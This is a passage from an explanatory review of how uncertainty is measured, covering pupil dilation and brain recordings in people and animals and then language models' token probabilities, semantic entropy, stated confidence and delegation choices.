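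Even the pupil response to a hidden card is not always strong. *Orienting versus inhibition* (klein Selle, Suchotzki and colleagues, 2023) let 37 people choose which cards to reveal and which to conceal, and paid them a euro for each success. The pupil response was very large (2.20 standard deviations) when people wanted to reveal a card, but only 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.075) when they wanted to conceal one. The researchers suggest that people had picked more memorable cards to reveal, which would make those cards stand out more. If so, the difference is weak evidence about how well people can suppress a pupil response.

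### Telling a lack of access from a withheld report

A wide pupil doesn't show whether the person is aware of what caused it. The card players knew which number they had picked. But in *A pupillometric signature of implicit learning of statistical regularities*, Binda and colleagues (2025) showed people a rapid sequence of images containing different numbers of items, in which certain numbers always came in pairs. None of the participants noticed the pairing, yet within three minutes their pupils had begun to fluctuate once a second, the rate at which the pairs repeated. Lenzoni and colleagues likewise found larger pupil responses after errors that people failed to report than after correct answers.

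The pupil does not respond to unnoticed patterns in every task. *Pupil-Linked Arousal Responds to Unconscious Surprisal* found that pupils widened when an event broke a rule people were unaware of, but only if they were paying attention to the stimulus. *Pupil diameter as an indicator of sound pair familiarity* used paired sounds to test for a rhythm like the one Binda and colleagues had found, and did not detect one in either of two experiments with about 30 people each. The lack of a pupil response is therefore poor evidence that the brain has not registered a pattern.

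One way to separate the explanations is to make the information easier to notice without giving people any new reason to be candid. Pelofi, de Gardelle and colleagues (2017) did this with Shepard tones in *Interindividual variability in auditory scene analysis revealed by confidence judgements*. Musicians and non-musicians both split their answers evenly on the ambiguous interval, but the musicians answered slowly and with low confidence, while the non-musicians answered quickly and with maximal confidence. When the researchers made the pure tones within each sound easier to pick out, the non-musicians became less confident. It is hard to see why a clearer sound would have made them admit doubts they had been hiding, so this is good evidence that they had not noticed the ambiguity. It also supports the same interpretation of the later pupil experiments.

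The opposite approach is to keep the stimulus the same and change the incentive to report. If people are withholding something, they should report it more often when honesty is rewarded, whereas a reward can't help someone who has nothing to report. Grassi and colleagues offered about half of the people in their first experiment better odds in a raffle for picking the photograph with the higher beauty rating. This made no reliable difference to how often they objected, but it did not test whether people would report more switches if they were paid to report them.

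A surprise memory test, like the one with the sheet of photographs, is useful when people remember the material well. It should include items that were never switched, so researchers can count false alarms. The test still measures what people can retrieve or work out later, so it helps to ask an open question before anyone mentions the manipulation.

Other bodily measures can sometimes reveal an effort to hide something. In the experiment by klein Selle and colleagues, people made fewer and longer fixations, blinked less and had a slower heartbeat in response to the chosen card only when they were trying to conceal it. But in *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, where the cards appeared in pairs, people hiding a card made more and shorter fixations. Because no fixed pattern of eye movements identifies concealment, a researcher would have to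 establish the pattern for each layout using people known to be concealing something.

### Whether a rough confidence scale could explain the result

Graves and colleagues found that response entropy predicted pupil size beyond stated confidence. Taken alone, that finding does not show that listeners lacked access to anything, because a confidence rating is an imperfect measure of what a person feels. Suppose a single feeling of doubt influences pupil size, response entropy and stated confidence. Let p, h and c be the strength of its correlation with each of them, ignoring the sign. If nothing else connects the three, the correlation between pupil size and entropy that remains after allowing for stated confidence is

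p·h·(1 − c²) / √((1 − p²c²)(1 − h²c²))

Suppose pupil size and entropy are each related to felt doubt, and to each other only through it. Adjusting for stated confidence then removes the correlation between them only if the confidence rating captures the doubt perfectly. With invented correlations of 0.3 between doubt and pupil size, 0.8 between doubt and entropy, and 0.6 in strength between doubt and the rating, the correlation between pupil size and entropy is 0.24 before the adjustment and 0.18 after it. Entropy would then predict pupil size beyond stated confidence even though the listeners were fully aware of their doubt.

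The stronger evidence is that stated confidence did not track entropy in these experiments. Random error in the ratings can weaken the relationship between the two but won't remove it from the average of many trials. In the invented example, confidence would still be noticeably lower for ambiguous pairs, and its correlation with entropy would be −0.48.

A rating scale could hide differences in confidence if its highest rating covers too wide a range. If people choose the highest rating whenever they feel more than 90% sure, they will give the same rating to a sound that leaves them 92% sure and one that leaves them 99% sure. A general tendency to give high ratings could have the same effect if it pushes many ratings up to the limit. Otherwise, adding the same amount to every rating leaves their order unchanged.

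The results of Pelofi and colleagues make this less likely, since non-musicians could and did give lower ratings when they heard the components better. But before that they had given maximal confidence, and slight doubts would not show at the top of the scale. To test this, an experimenter could play two pairs of tones and ask the listener which of their two answers they are surer of. A listener with even a slight feeling of doubt should pick the less ambiguous pair more than half the time, while one with no access to the ambiguity should do no better than chance.

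### What the pupil can say about one trial

Response entropy is calculated from a set of answers, so the tone experiments show that pupils were wider on average for sounds that got mixed responses, but not that a researcher could predict from one pupil response whether the listener would change her answer next time.

Grassi and colleagues tested whether pupil size could classify single trials as switched or unswitched. They set a threshold using everyone except one person, applied it to that person's trials, and repeated this for each person in turn. The threshold was right on 65.5% of trials with photographs and 60.8% with faces, where guessing would have been right on slightly more than half. The same method did no better than chance at predicting whether people would object to a switch.

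When switches are uncommon, a method with 65.5% accuracy can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If it were equally accurate on switched and unswitched trials, then in a session with 8 switches among 30 trials, it would flag about 5 of the switches and about 8 of the other 22 trials.

Tests that classify individuals can be more accurate when they combine many responses and several measures. *Combining blink, pupil, and response time measures in a concealed knowledge test* reports high hit rates and few false alarms with this approach, but the eye measures added little to response time. Their main advantage may be that an examiner can record them without people's knowledge, which would make it harder for people to cheat by controlling how quickly they answer.

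## Brain recordings and the other causes of pupil dilation

Uncertainty is only one of many things that widen the pupil, which is partly why a single pupil response is a poor guide to what someone is thinking. Brain recordings help explain how uncertainty could affect the pupil, and why surprise, effort and loud noises also affect it.

### The route from the brainstem to the iris

Most explanations start with the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline. Its neurons branch throughout the forebrain, where noradrenaline changes how other neurons respond. They usually fire one to five times a second, with occasional short bursts. On the usual account, an uncertain decision sets off a burst, which releases noradrenaline in the cortex and also acts on the nerves that control the iris. The noradrenaline in the cortex never reaches the eye,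 so the pupil response is a separate effect of the same burst.

The iris has two muscles. The sphincter, a ring around the pupil, narrows it, and the dilator pulls it open. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, signals the dilator through the spinal cord and a cluster of nerve cells in the neck. The parasympathetic system signals the sphincter through a nucleus in the midbrain. The locus coeruleus can therefore widen the pupil by exciting the dilator's nerves or by inhibiting the sphincter's.

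Liu, Rodenkirch and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Lateralization of Pupil Dilation Evoked by Locus Coeruleus Activation*, stimulated the locus coeruleus on one side of the brain in lightly anaesthetised rats. Both pupils widened, but the one on the stimulated side widened more. The difference shrank when they removed the cluster of nerve cells in the neck on that side. They concluded that the locus coeruleus acts on both the dilator and sphincter muscles of the eye on the stimulated side, but only on the sphincter of the other eye.

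The two muscles also act at different speeds. When something alerts a person, the sphincter's part of the dilation comes after 600 to 900 milliseconds and the dilator's after about 1,200, according to the 2023 review *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data*.

### Recording and stimulating the locus coeruleus

The locus coeruleus is small and deep in the brain, so researchers rarely record from it directly. Siddhartha Joshi and colleagues did so in 2016, in rhesus macaques that were holding their gaze nearly still. Neurons in the locus coeruleus tended to fire before the pupil widened, by an average of 335 milliseconds according to the review *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation*. Brief electrical stimulation of the locus coeruleus also widened the pupil, so its activity can cause dilation.

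The locus coeruleus does not necessarily cause every dilation. Joshi's team found similar relationships between spikes and pupil size in the inferior and superior colliculi, two midbrain structures, and in two parts of the cingulate cortex, although the timing and reliability differed. They suggested that pupil size might reflect activity that the locus coeruleus coordinates across several regions. The brain-imaging study *Pupil size reflects activation of subcortical ascending arousal system nuclei during rest* also linked pupil size in people to other nuclei that regulate arousal.

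Even when locus coeruleus activity causes the pupil to dilate, pupil size is an imprecise measure of that activity. Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*, found that mouse pupils widened more when the locus coeruleus produced more spikes. But the relationship varied so much that pupil size could accurately predict only a small fraction of the activity from moment to moment. When they stimulated the locus coeruleus with identical pulses of light, the size of the dilation varied considerably from one session to the next.

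Noradrenaline is even harder to measure in people. Bang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Noradrenaline tracks emotional modulation of attention in human amygdala*, measured it in three epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the amygdala, which processes emotion and receives many connections from the locus coeruleus. On each trial the patients saw a checkerboard or, a fifth of the time, a photograph. In some blocks the photographs were emotionally arousing. The researchers estimated noradrenaline from electrical measurements at the electrodes, using a model trained on measurements in solutions of known concentration.

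Averaged over all trials, the changes in noradrenaline and pupil size over time had a correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.74 for highly arousing photographs and −0.59 for photographs low in arousal, where pupils tended to be wider when noradrenaline was lower. Bang and colleagues suggest that the pupil and the noradrenaline system share only some inputs, so a strong event drives both together, but without one, their separate inputs can move them in opposite directions. The correlations compare average curves from three people, so they don't show how well a pupil response would predict noradrenaline on a single trial.

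Researchers have also used the pupil to infer how the locus coeruleus is operating. According to an influential theory, people perform best at moderate arousal, when its neurons fire at a moderate baseline rate and respond strongly to events (the phasic mode). In the tonic mode, arousal and baseline firing are high and responses to events are weak, which makes people easily distracted. Similarly, a pupil that is already wide tends to widen less. This similarity suggests but does not prove that a wide pupil with small responses is a sign of the tonic mode.

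Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026), in *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy*, tested this by recording pupil size and locus coeruleus activity in awake monkeys, just before and just after a beep. The relationship between baseline and response in the pupil did not predict the same relationship in locus coeruleus neurons, or vice versa. One possible reason is that a wide pupil has less room to widen, whatever the neurons are doing. The researchers acknowledge that pupil size can still reflect locus coeruleus activity.

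The link between uncertainty and the locus coeruleus has less support than the link between the locus coeruleus and the pupil. In *The role of the locus coeruleus in eye movements* (2026), Acar and Smith recorded from single neurons in monkeys that had to detect a change on a screen and report it by moving their eyes. Most of the neurons fired around the time of the eye movement, and few responded to the images. How strongly they fired did not depend on the trial's difficulty or on whether the monkey was right, although a signal of decision uncertainty should vary with both. However, in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species* (2020), de Gee, Tsetsos and colleagues cite their own earlier brain-imaging experiment in people, in which rapid dilations during decisions accompanied responses in the locus coeruleus and other brainstem nuclei.

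The disagreement has limited bearing on the dot experiments. Urai and colleagues compared pupil size with uncertainty directly, so their result would stand even if the signal reached the eye by another route. A burst at the moment of responding can't explain the result either, because observers pressed a button on every trial, yet their pupils were widest after errors on strong evidence. The recordings do undermine the habit of treating a wide pupil as a measurement of noradrenaline.

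### Uncertainty, surprise, effort and changes of belief

Even a perfect recording of the locus coeruleus would not show what its activity means. Psychologists have proposed that dilation reflects uncertainty, surprise, effort or a change in what a person believes. These often occur together. For example, a person asked a hard question has to think harder, is less sure of the answer and learns more from hearing the right one.

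Effort explains some results that uncertainty does not. Cole, Lightman and colleagues (2022), in *Tonic and phasic effects of reward on the pupil*, found that people's pupils were larger throughout blocks of trials with a high reward. A larger reward gives people a reason to try harder without making the evidence weaker. Effort is a weaker explanation for the large pupils after errors on easy trials in the dot experiments.

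In 2019, Alexandre Zénon proposed that a single quantity lies behind all these effects, namely information gain, the amount by which an event changes a person's beliefs. Its usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If qᵢ is the probability a person gave to possibility i before the event and pᵢ the probability afterwards, then

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the beliefs stay the same, and it grows as they move further from where they began.

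Suppose Tom has a die that is either fair or loaded so that it always lands on six, and he thinks the two are equally likely. He rolls a six. A loaded die is six times as likely as a fair one to land on six, so he should now give a probability of 6/7 to the die being loaded. The divergence is 6/7 × log₂(12/7) + 1/7 × log₂(2/7), or about 0.41 bits. The six was not very surprising, because he had given it a 58% chance. If he had known that the die was fair, a six would have been more surprising, with a chance of only 17%, but he would have learned nothing about the die and the divergence would be zero. His pupils should therefore widen more with the fair die if they track surprise, and more with the suspect die if they track information gain.

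Colizoli and a different group of colleagues tested the proposal on two datasets in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* (2025). In one, people used cues to predict whether a striped pattern would tilt left or right, and learned whether they were right when the pattern appeared. In the other, people first saw letters paired with colours, some pairs more often than others, while doing an unrelated task. They then judged which letter and colour had gone together most often, and received feedback. For each trial, the researchers calculated how much an ideal learner's beliefs would have changed and compared this with the pupil's response to the outcome.

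Information gain accounted for a significant share of the variation in pupil size shortly after the outcome in both tasks, but pupils widened as information gain increased in one task and narrowed in the other. Earlier results are also mixed, as noted in the same study. In 2013, O'Reilly and colleagues found smaller dilations with more information gain, while in 2025 Fleischmann and colleagues found larger ones in two listening tasks. In a 2024 experiment by Shirama and colleagues, the direction of the effect depended on how well people performed.

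The 2025 study describes its results as broadly consistent with Zénon's idea, because information gain was related to pupil size in both tasks. But the direction of that relationship reversed between the tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the idea, in which learning more always means a wider pupil. This may be partly because the calculation uses an ideal learner's beliefs, which may differ from the participants' own. The two tasks also differed in so many ways that it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Until that is known, researchers starting on a new task cannot tell in advance whether a wide pupil means a person has learned a lot or a little.

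Matthew Nassar's group at Brown University proposed a more specific role for surprise in an August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The group suggests that pupils widen when people replace their mental context, the set of assumptions they hold about their situation. Brown University's *Why do people's pupils dilate when they're surprised* describes how 63 people saw coloured squares, reported the colours and predicted which would come next. Pupil recordings from 60 of them showed dilation when a colour did not match the prediction.

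When the colours were close to what people expected, their reports were biased towards the expectation. Larger pupil responses were associated with less of this bias and with changes in how much people adjusted their next prediction. An earlier version of the study, *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioral optimization*, states that the team registered five predictions in advance and confirmed all of them, so it is unlikely that they fitted the theory to the results afterwards. Like the 2017 dot experiment, the study does not establish whether arousal caused the changes in behaviour.

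The loss of bias fits other findings in which a larger pupil response also went with less influence from earlier expectations or habits. De Gee and colleagues asked people and mice to detect a faint tone in noise. Both reported it too rarely, but this bias was weaker on trials with large pupil responses. In a further experiment with 15 people, the tone was present on 30% of trials in some blocks and 70% in others, which made people lean towards "no" in the first kind of block and "yes" in the second. Both leanings were weaker on trials with large pupil responses. Urai and colleagues had found that the tendency to repeat a choice vanished after large pupil responses.

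If Nassar's group is right, a wide pupil doesn't necessarily mean that someone is unsure, because a person who sees an unexpected colour may be quite certain that the situation has changed.

### Widening the pupil with irrelevant noise

*Task-irrelevant stimuli robustly drive phasic pupil-linked arousal* (Hebisch, Van Puyenbroeck and colleagues, 2026) most clearly demonstrates that a pupil can widen for reasons unrelated to a decision. About 30 people memorised spoken words, and a similar number memorised pictures. The next day, they judged whether each item in a longer list was old or new and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On some trials on both days, three seconds of white noise played at 75 decibels, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. The noise carried no information about the task.

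Pupils widened by about 10% at the peak and stayed wider for roughly four seconds. The widening was larger than the difference in pupil size between words that people later remembered and words they forgot. Yet the noise had no detectable effect on confidence, whether it played during learning or during the test. The statistics favoured no effect in most comparisons but were inconclusive for noise played just before a word in the test.

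The experiment also shows why a correlation with pupil size may not hold when an experimenter changes the pupil's size. On trials without noise, people with larger pupil responses to an item were more inclined to call it old. When the noise enlarged the pupil, people were no more or less inclined to call items old. The noise may have activated different neurons from those involved in a decision, even though the effect on the eye looked the same.

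Other causes of dilation make a wide pupil weaker evidence of uncertainty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person is unsure on a quarter of trials, and the pupil widens noticeably on 60% of those and 20% of the others. Half of all wide pupils then come from unsure trials. If a noise that always widens the pupil is played on a random 40% of trials, the pupil is wide on 76% of the unsure trials and 52% of the others. Only about a third of wide pupils now come from unsure trials, which is not much more than the quarter one would guess without measuring anything.

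An experimenter who knows when a noise played can leave those trials out. Noise at random moments also does limited harm to an average, because it affects sure and unsure trials alike. A cause that rises and falls with uncertainty, such as effort or response time, is a more serious problem because it can produce a difference between the two kinds of trial on its own. Outside the laboratory, a person may hear a door slam, shift their attention or think of something upsetting without anyone recording it. Researchers can safely infer uncertainty from a wide pupil only when the other causes are constant or when they have measured those causes and allowed for their effects.

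### Reading precision from the visual cortex

Researchers can also look for uncertainty in the brain activity that represents what a person is judging. Geurts, Ling and Jehee (2024) did this while also recording pupil size in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Modulates Precision of Stimulus Representation in Cortex*. Each of the 32 participants lay in a scanner and saw a faint striped pattern at a random angle for 1.5 seconds. Six seconds later, they rotated a bar to match the remembered angle, then rated their confidence on a sliding scale.

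The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each person, the researchers chose 2,000 small volumes of tissue in the early visual cortex. Using all but one run of the experiment, they fitted a model of how strongly each volume responded to each angle and how the random variation in the responses was related. They then applied the model to the remaining run. If b is the pattern of activity on a trial and s a possible angle, Bayes' rule gives

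p(s | b) ∝ p(b | s)

because every angle was equally likely beforehand. The result is a probability for every possible angle. If the activity fits only angles between 40 and 50 degrees, the distribution is narrow and the representation is precise. If the activity fits anything from 20 to 70 degrees, the distribution is wide. The researchers call its width the decoded uncertainty, and they can calculate it without asking the person anything.

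The angle with the best support correlated with the true one at 0.60. The width was also informative, but much less so. When Geurts and colleagues sorted each person's trials into ten groups by decoded uncertainty, answers varied more in the groups with higher uncertainty (correlation 0.13). In an earlier analysis of the same data, published in 2022, people reported lower confidence when the decoded uncertainty was higher. Visual cortex activity, behaviour and self-reports therefore agreed to some extent.

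The pupil was larger when the cortical representation was more precise, and larger on the trials with the highest confidence than on those with the lowest, which is the opposite of what the dot and click experiments might suggest. Timing could reconcile the results. The pupil began to widen before the pattern appeared, when there was nothing yet to be uncertain about. Geurts and colleagues think that higher arousal made the visual cortex represent the pattern more precisely. Urai and colleagues measured the pupil after the choice, when uncertainty about the answer could affect it. A wide pupil might therefore reflect alertness before an easy judgement or uncertainty after a hard one.

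A wider pupil slightly blurs the image on the retina, so optics cannot explain the gain in precision. Attention might explain it, since it also sharpens visual representations and affects the pupil. The researchers did not manipulate arousal, and they say their experiment could not separate arousal from attention.

On single trials, the correlation between the pupil and decoded uncertainty was tiny, with a magnitude of 0.023. Geurts and colleagues argue that the true effect is larger because the scanner adds so much noise. People judge slanted lines less precisely than horizontal or vertical ones, yet in this experiment the angle of the pattern correlated with decoded uncertainty at only 0.025. This suggests that arousal matters about as much as the angle, but it doesn't make the pupil more useful for judging how precise the representation was on a particular trial.

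Reading a language model's hidden states is more like the fMRI method than like measuring a person's pupils. With hidden states and fMRI, researchers take many measurements from inside the system, fit a statistical model to some of the data and test it on the rest. These measurements also relate to the specific thing being judged, whereas pupil width could reflect almost anything that arouses the person.

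Decoded uncertainty differs from decision uncertainty because it describes activity in the visual cortex while the pattern was on the screen, so it leaves out whatever the person forgot during the six-second wait. The distribution can also be narrow but centred on the wrong angle, which would make it as misleading as Mira's confidence about New York.

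## What a model's answers and choices show about its uncertainty

Most people who use a language model cannot read its hidden states, just as most people in conversation cannot scan each other's brains. They can still compare the model's stated confidence with its behaviour. Some companies disclose the token probabilities behind an answer. Anyone can ask a question several times to see whether the answers agree, or give the model the option not to answer and see when it takes it.

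### The probability of the chosen answer

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is one of a few fixed options. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the softmax to only the options' scores and take the probability of the option the model chose.

Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so that longer answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer and a two-token answer both score 90% with averaging, instead of 35% and 81%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this adjustment but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't solve a bigger problem. A model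 that is sure the answer is Rome might begin with "Rome", "It's" or "The", and because these openings share the probability, each one gets less.

Even on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities can be a mediocre guide to correctness. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75 on difficult science and trivia questions. Models that wrote out their reasoning first tended to give their final answer a probability so close to 100% that it varied little between questions. By that point the answer presumably follows from the reasoning, so any doubt would have to show up earlier in the text.

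### Disagreement among repeated answers

Asking the question several times and grouping the answers by meaning avoids the problem of wording. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting measure semantic entropy. Their *Nature* paper is the standard reference for the method, which three of the paper's four authors had introduced at a conference the year before.

Suppose a researcher asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics and draws five answers:

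- St. Louis
- The Games were in St. Louis
- St. Louis hosted them
- Chicago
- London

Next, software sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge this. The five answers above form three groups, containing three, one and one. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

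H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

If the researcher had counted exact wordings instead, all five answers would have differed, and the entropy would have been 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers.

This version needs only the text of the answers. If the token probabilities are available, the researcher can instead weight each answer by its probability. Suppose the three St. Louis answers score 0.5 each after the adjustment for length, Chicago 0.3 and London 0.2. The scores add up to 2, so dividing by 2 gives shares of 75% for St. Louis, 15% for Chicago and 10% for London. The entropy is then 1.05 bits. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

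The software that groups a model's answers can separate answers that are compatible. Researchers asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave the year 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

The main test used six models and five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to arithmetic problems. The researchers drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at a temperature of 0.1 to check accuracy. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning. For longer texts, such as biographies, they had software split the passage into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions.

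Semantic entropy's performance since then has depended on the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark, and 0.825 for a combination of 31 measures that includes it. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes SINdex, a 2025 variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by a numerical measure of similarity. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions training probes to provide the semantic entropy signal from hidden states, which avoids the computation that repeated sampling requires.

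Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten answers with stated confidence in five small models. Besides calibration, they measured resolution, which is high when accuracy differs a lot between answers with high and low scores:

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − overall accuracy)²

On 842 questions, agreement had a resolution of 0.064, compared with 0.032 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but mainly because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. Like Tom's constant 70%, it was well calibrated but did not help much in finding the errors.

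Graves and colleagues measured each listener's uncertainty in the same way, by the entropy of their answers to the same pair of tones. They didn't need to group answers by meaning because there were only two, up or down. This entropy was the standard against which they compared the implicit signal, pupil dilation. Semantic entropy therefore corresponds to the variation in listeners' answers, not to their pupil dilation. Repeated answers are also easier to keep independent with a model, because a researcher can start each run afresh, while a listener may remember an earlier answer.

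### How closely stated confidence follows these measures

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 30 publicly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all small by current standards. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and two tasks with free-form answers. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

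On the classification tasks, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual questions averaged 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. This is the relevant correlation for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers averaged each measure for every combination of task, model and prompt and then compared the averages. Much of this higher correlation came from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among base models alone the correlation was 0.26, and among instruction-tuned models it was almost exactly zero.

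The evidence is thin for the paper's claim that the link is stronger on easier tasks. Across the eight tasks, the trend was positive but far from statistically significant (p = 0.49). It became significant (p = 0.04) when the researchers left out one task, in which models had to spot a humorous misspelling of a band or film name. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, 30 showed a positive trend, more than chance would predict, but the average trend was close to zero.

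Zhang and colleagues also paired the base and instruction-tuned models:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | < 0.001 |

Instruction-tuned models differed most clearly in calibration, reporting confidence that was further from their actual accuracy. The gap between their reported confidence and their token probabilities was only slightly larger, and the correlation between the two was, if anything, a little higher.

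We cannot tell from a weak correlation which measure is wrong. Token probabilities can be wrong too, and the researchers do not treat them as the truth about a model's uncertainty. The correlation is also weak partly because the measures varied little. Many models rated nearly every answer between 8 and 10, and the larger instruction-tuned models gave most of their chosen options a probability near 100%.

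Some of the variation in the ratings was unrelated to the question. In an experiment with three models, the researchers put a remark before each question that praised the model, criticised it or mentioned something irrelevant, such as a talk with a toaster about philosophy. All three kinds of remark raised the average rating and weakened the correlation between the ratings and token probability. Praise raised the average most, from 8.4 to 8.8. Telling a model to make its rating match its token probabilities had no significant effect.

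For the free-form tasks, the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, using five answers per question. The results depended heavily on the task. Among ten instruction-tuned models, the correlation averaged about 0.40 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only about 0.08 on questions that formed part of a conversation about a passage. (The researchers reversed the sign of the entropy, so a positive number means that higher ratings went with more consistent answers.)

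### A test in which stated confidence did better

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) judged self-report more favourably in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked two more recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 TriviaQA questions and had each model state its confidence with its answer. They then asked it how likely the answer was to be right, and separately sampled three more answers and counted how many matched the first. After checking the apparent errors by hand, they dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed.

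| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence was a much better guide to errors than agreement, partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a wrong claim about the origin of the ambulance, came up again in all three extra answers. No right answer can score higher than three matches out of three, so these errors could at best tie with the right answers, which AUROC counts as half a win. For DeepSeek, agreement could therefore have reached an AUROC of at most (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.78, barely above its actual score.

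Three extra answers are too few to show that an error is consistent. A model that gives a certain wrong answer 70% of the time will repeat it three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), but ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. More samples would have exposed some of these errors, and semantic entropy is usually calculated from ten.

The small number of errors is a more serious weakness. DeepSeek made only nine, so each determines a ninth of its AUROC. Moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11. The difference between stated confidence and agreement is 0.19, less than the effect of moving two errors. For Sonnet, the difference is little more than the effect of moving one. Meyer and colleagues warn that so few errors limit what the comparison can establish. They also checked answers by hand and found that the automatic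 scoring had marked seven right answers as wrong, which would have looked like overconfidence.

The result is compatible with the 30-model study, which tested whether stated confidence matches token probability, not whether it predicts errors. It is harder to reconcile with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that agreement worked better. They used much smaller models, drew ten answers and included harder questions, any of which could explain the difference.

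A high AUROC also does not show what stated confidence tracks. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a model could score well by recognising them without any sense of its own knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models. When they excluded the items on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. Meyer and colleagues had only two models, so they could not run a comparable test.

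### Handing the question to someone else

Researchers have long used choices to study uncertainty in animals, since a choice can reveal uncertainty without a confidence rating. In a typical opt-out test, a monkey might judge which of two lines is longer, earning a reward if it is right, or decline the trial. According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, monkeys decline the trials they are most likely to get wrong. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes Robert Hampton's memory version, in which macaques declined more tests when they had to remember a picture for longer.

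Ackerman adapted the idea for language models in the Delegate Game. A model first answers a set of questions normally, as a baseline. In the game, it sees each question again and can either answer it or hand it to a teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions that show how often the teammate is right. A model that can use its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it got wrong or was unsure of at baseline.

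A model could also succeed by handing over questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore removed the part of each decision that he could predict from the question's topic, length and similar features. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, many models still tended to hand over the questions they had got wrong at baseline, but the correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on four sets of questions. Baseline entropy, calculated from the token probabilities of the multiple-choice options, predicted the choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that token probabilities measured beforehand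 predict when models decline to answer, and that adding stated confidence improves the prediction.

A question's surface features often predicted a model's choice at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Relying on these features sometimes led to poor choices, as when several models handed over more of the questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Liu and colleagues mention the sceptical view that models only appear to monitor themselves because they reproduce patterns in their training data. Choices based on how hard a question looks fit that view well. The link between choices and baseline entropy that remains after the adjustments fits it less well, although Ackerman acknowledges that he may have missed some cues.

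Animal researchers face the same objection. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, explain that an animal might just learn which stimuli tend to go unrewarded. This risk is considerable because, as *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the opt-out strategically. Researchers have therefore tested whether the behaviour carries over to new tasks, and delayed feedback so that the animal cannot connect it with a particular trial. The Delegate Game gives a model no rewards to learn from, but the model may already have learned from its training text what a hard question looks like.

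Another objection is that an animal may opt out only because no answer attracts it strongly, without judging its own knowledge. Researchers can rule this out by making the animal choose before it sees the test. Ackerman did something similar with selected models that had done well, making them decide whether to answer or delegate before they could give an answer. Their decisions still generally followed baseline entropy, though less closely.

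Neither change shows that an animal or a model knows it is uncertain. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing one is in it, and behaviour alone can hardly show whether that knowledge is present. This matters less for checking a stated confidence level, because a choice can be informative even without self-knowledge.

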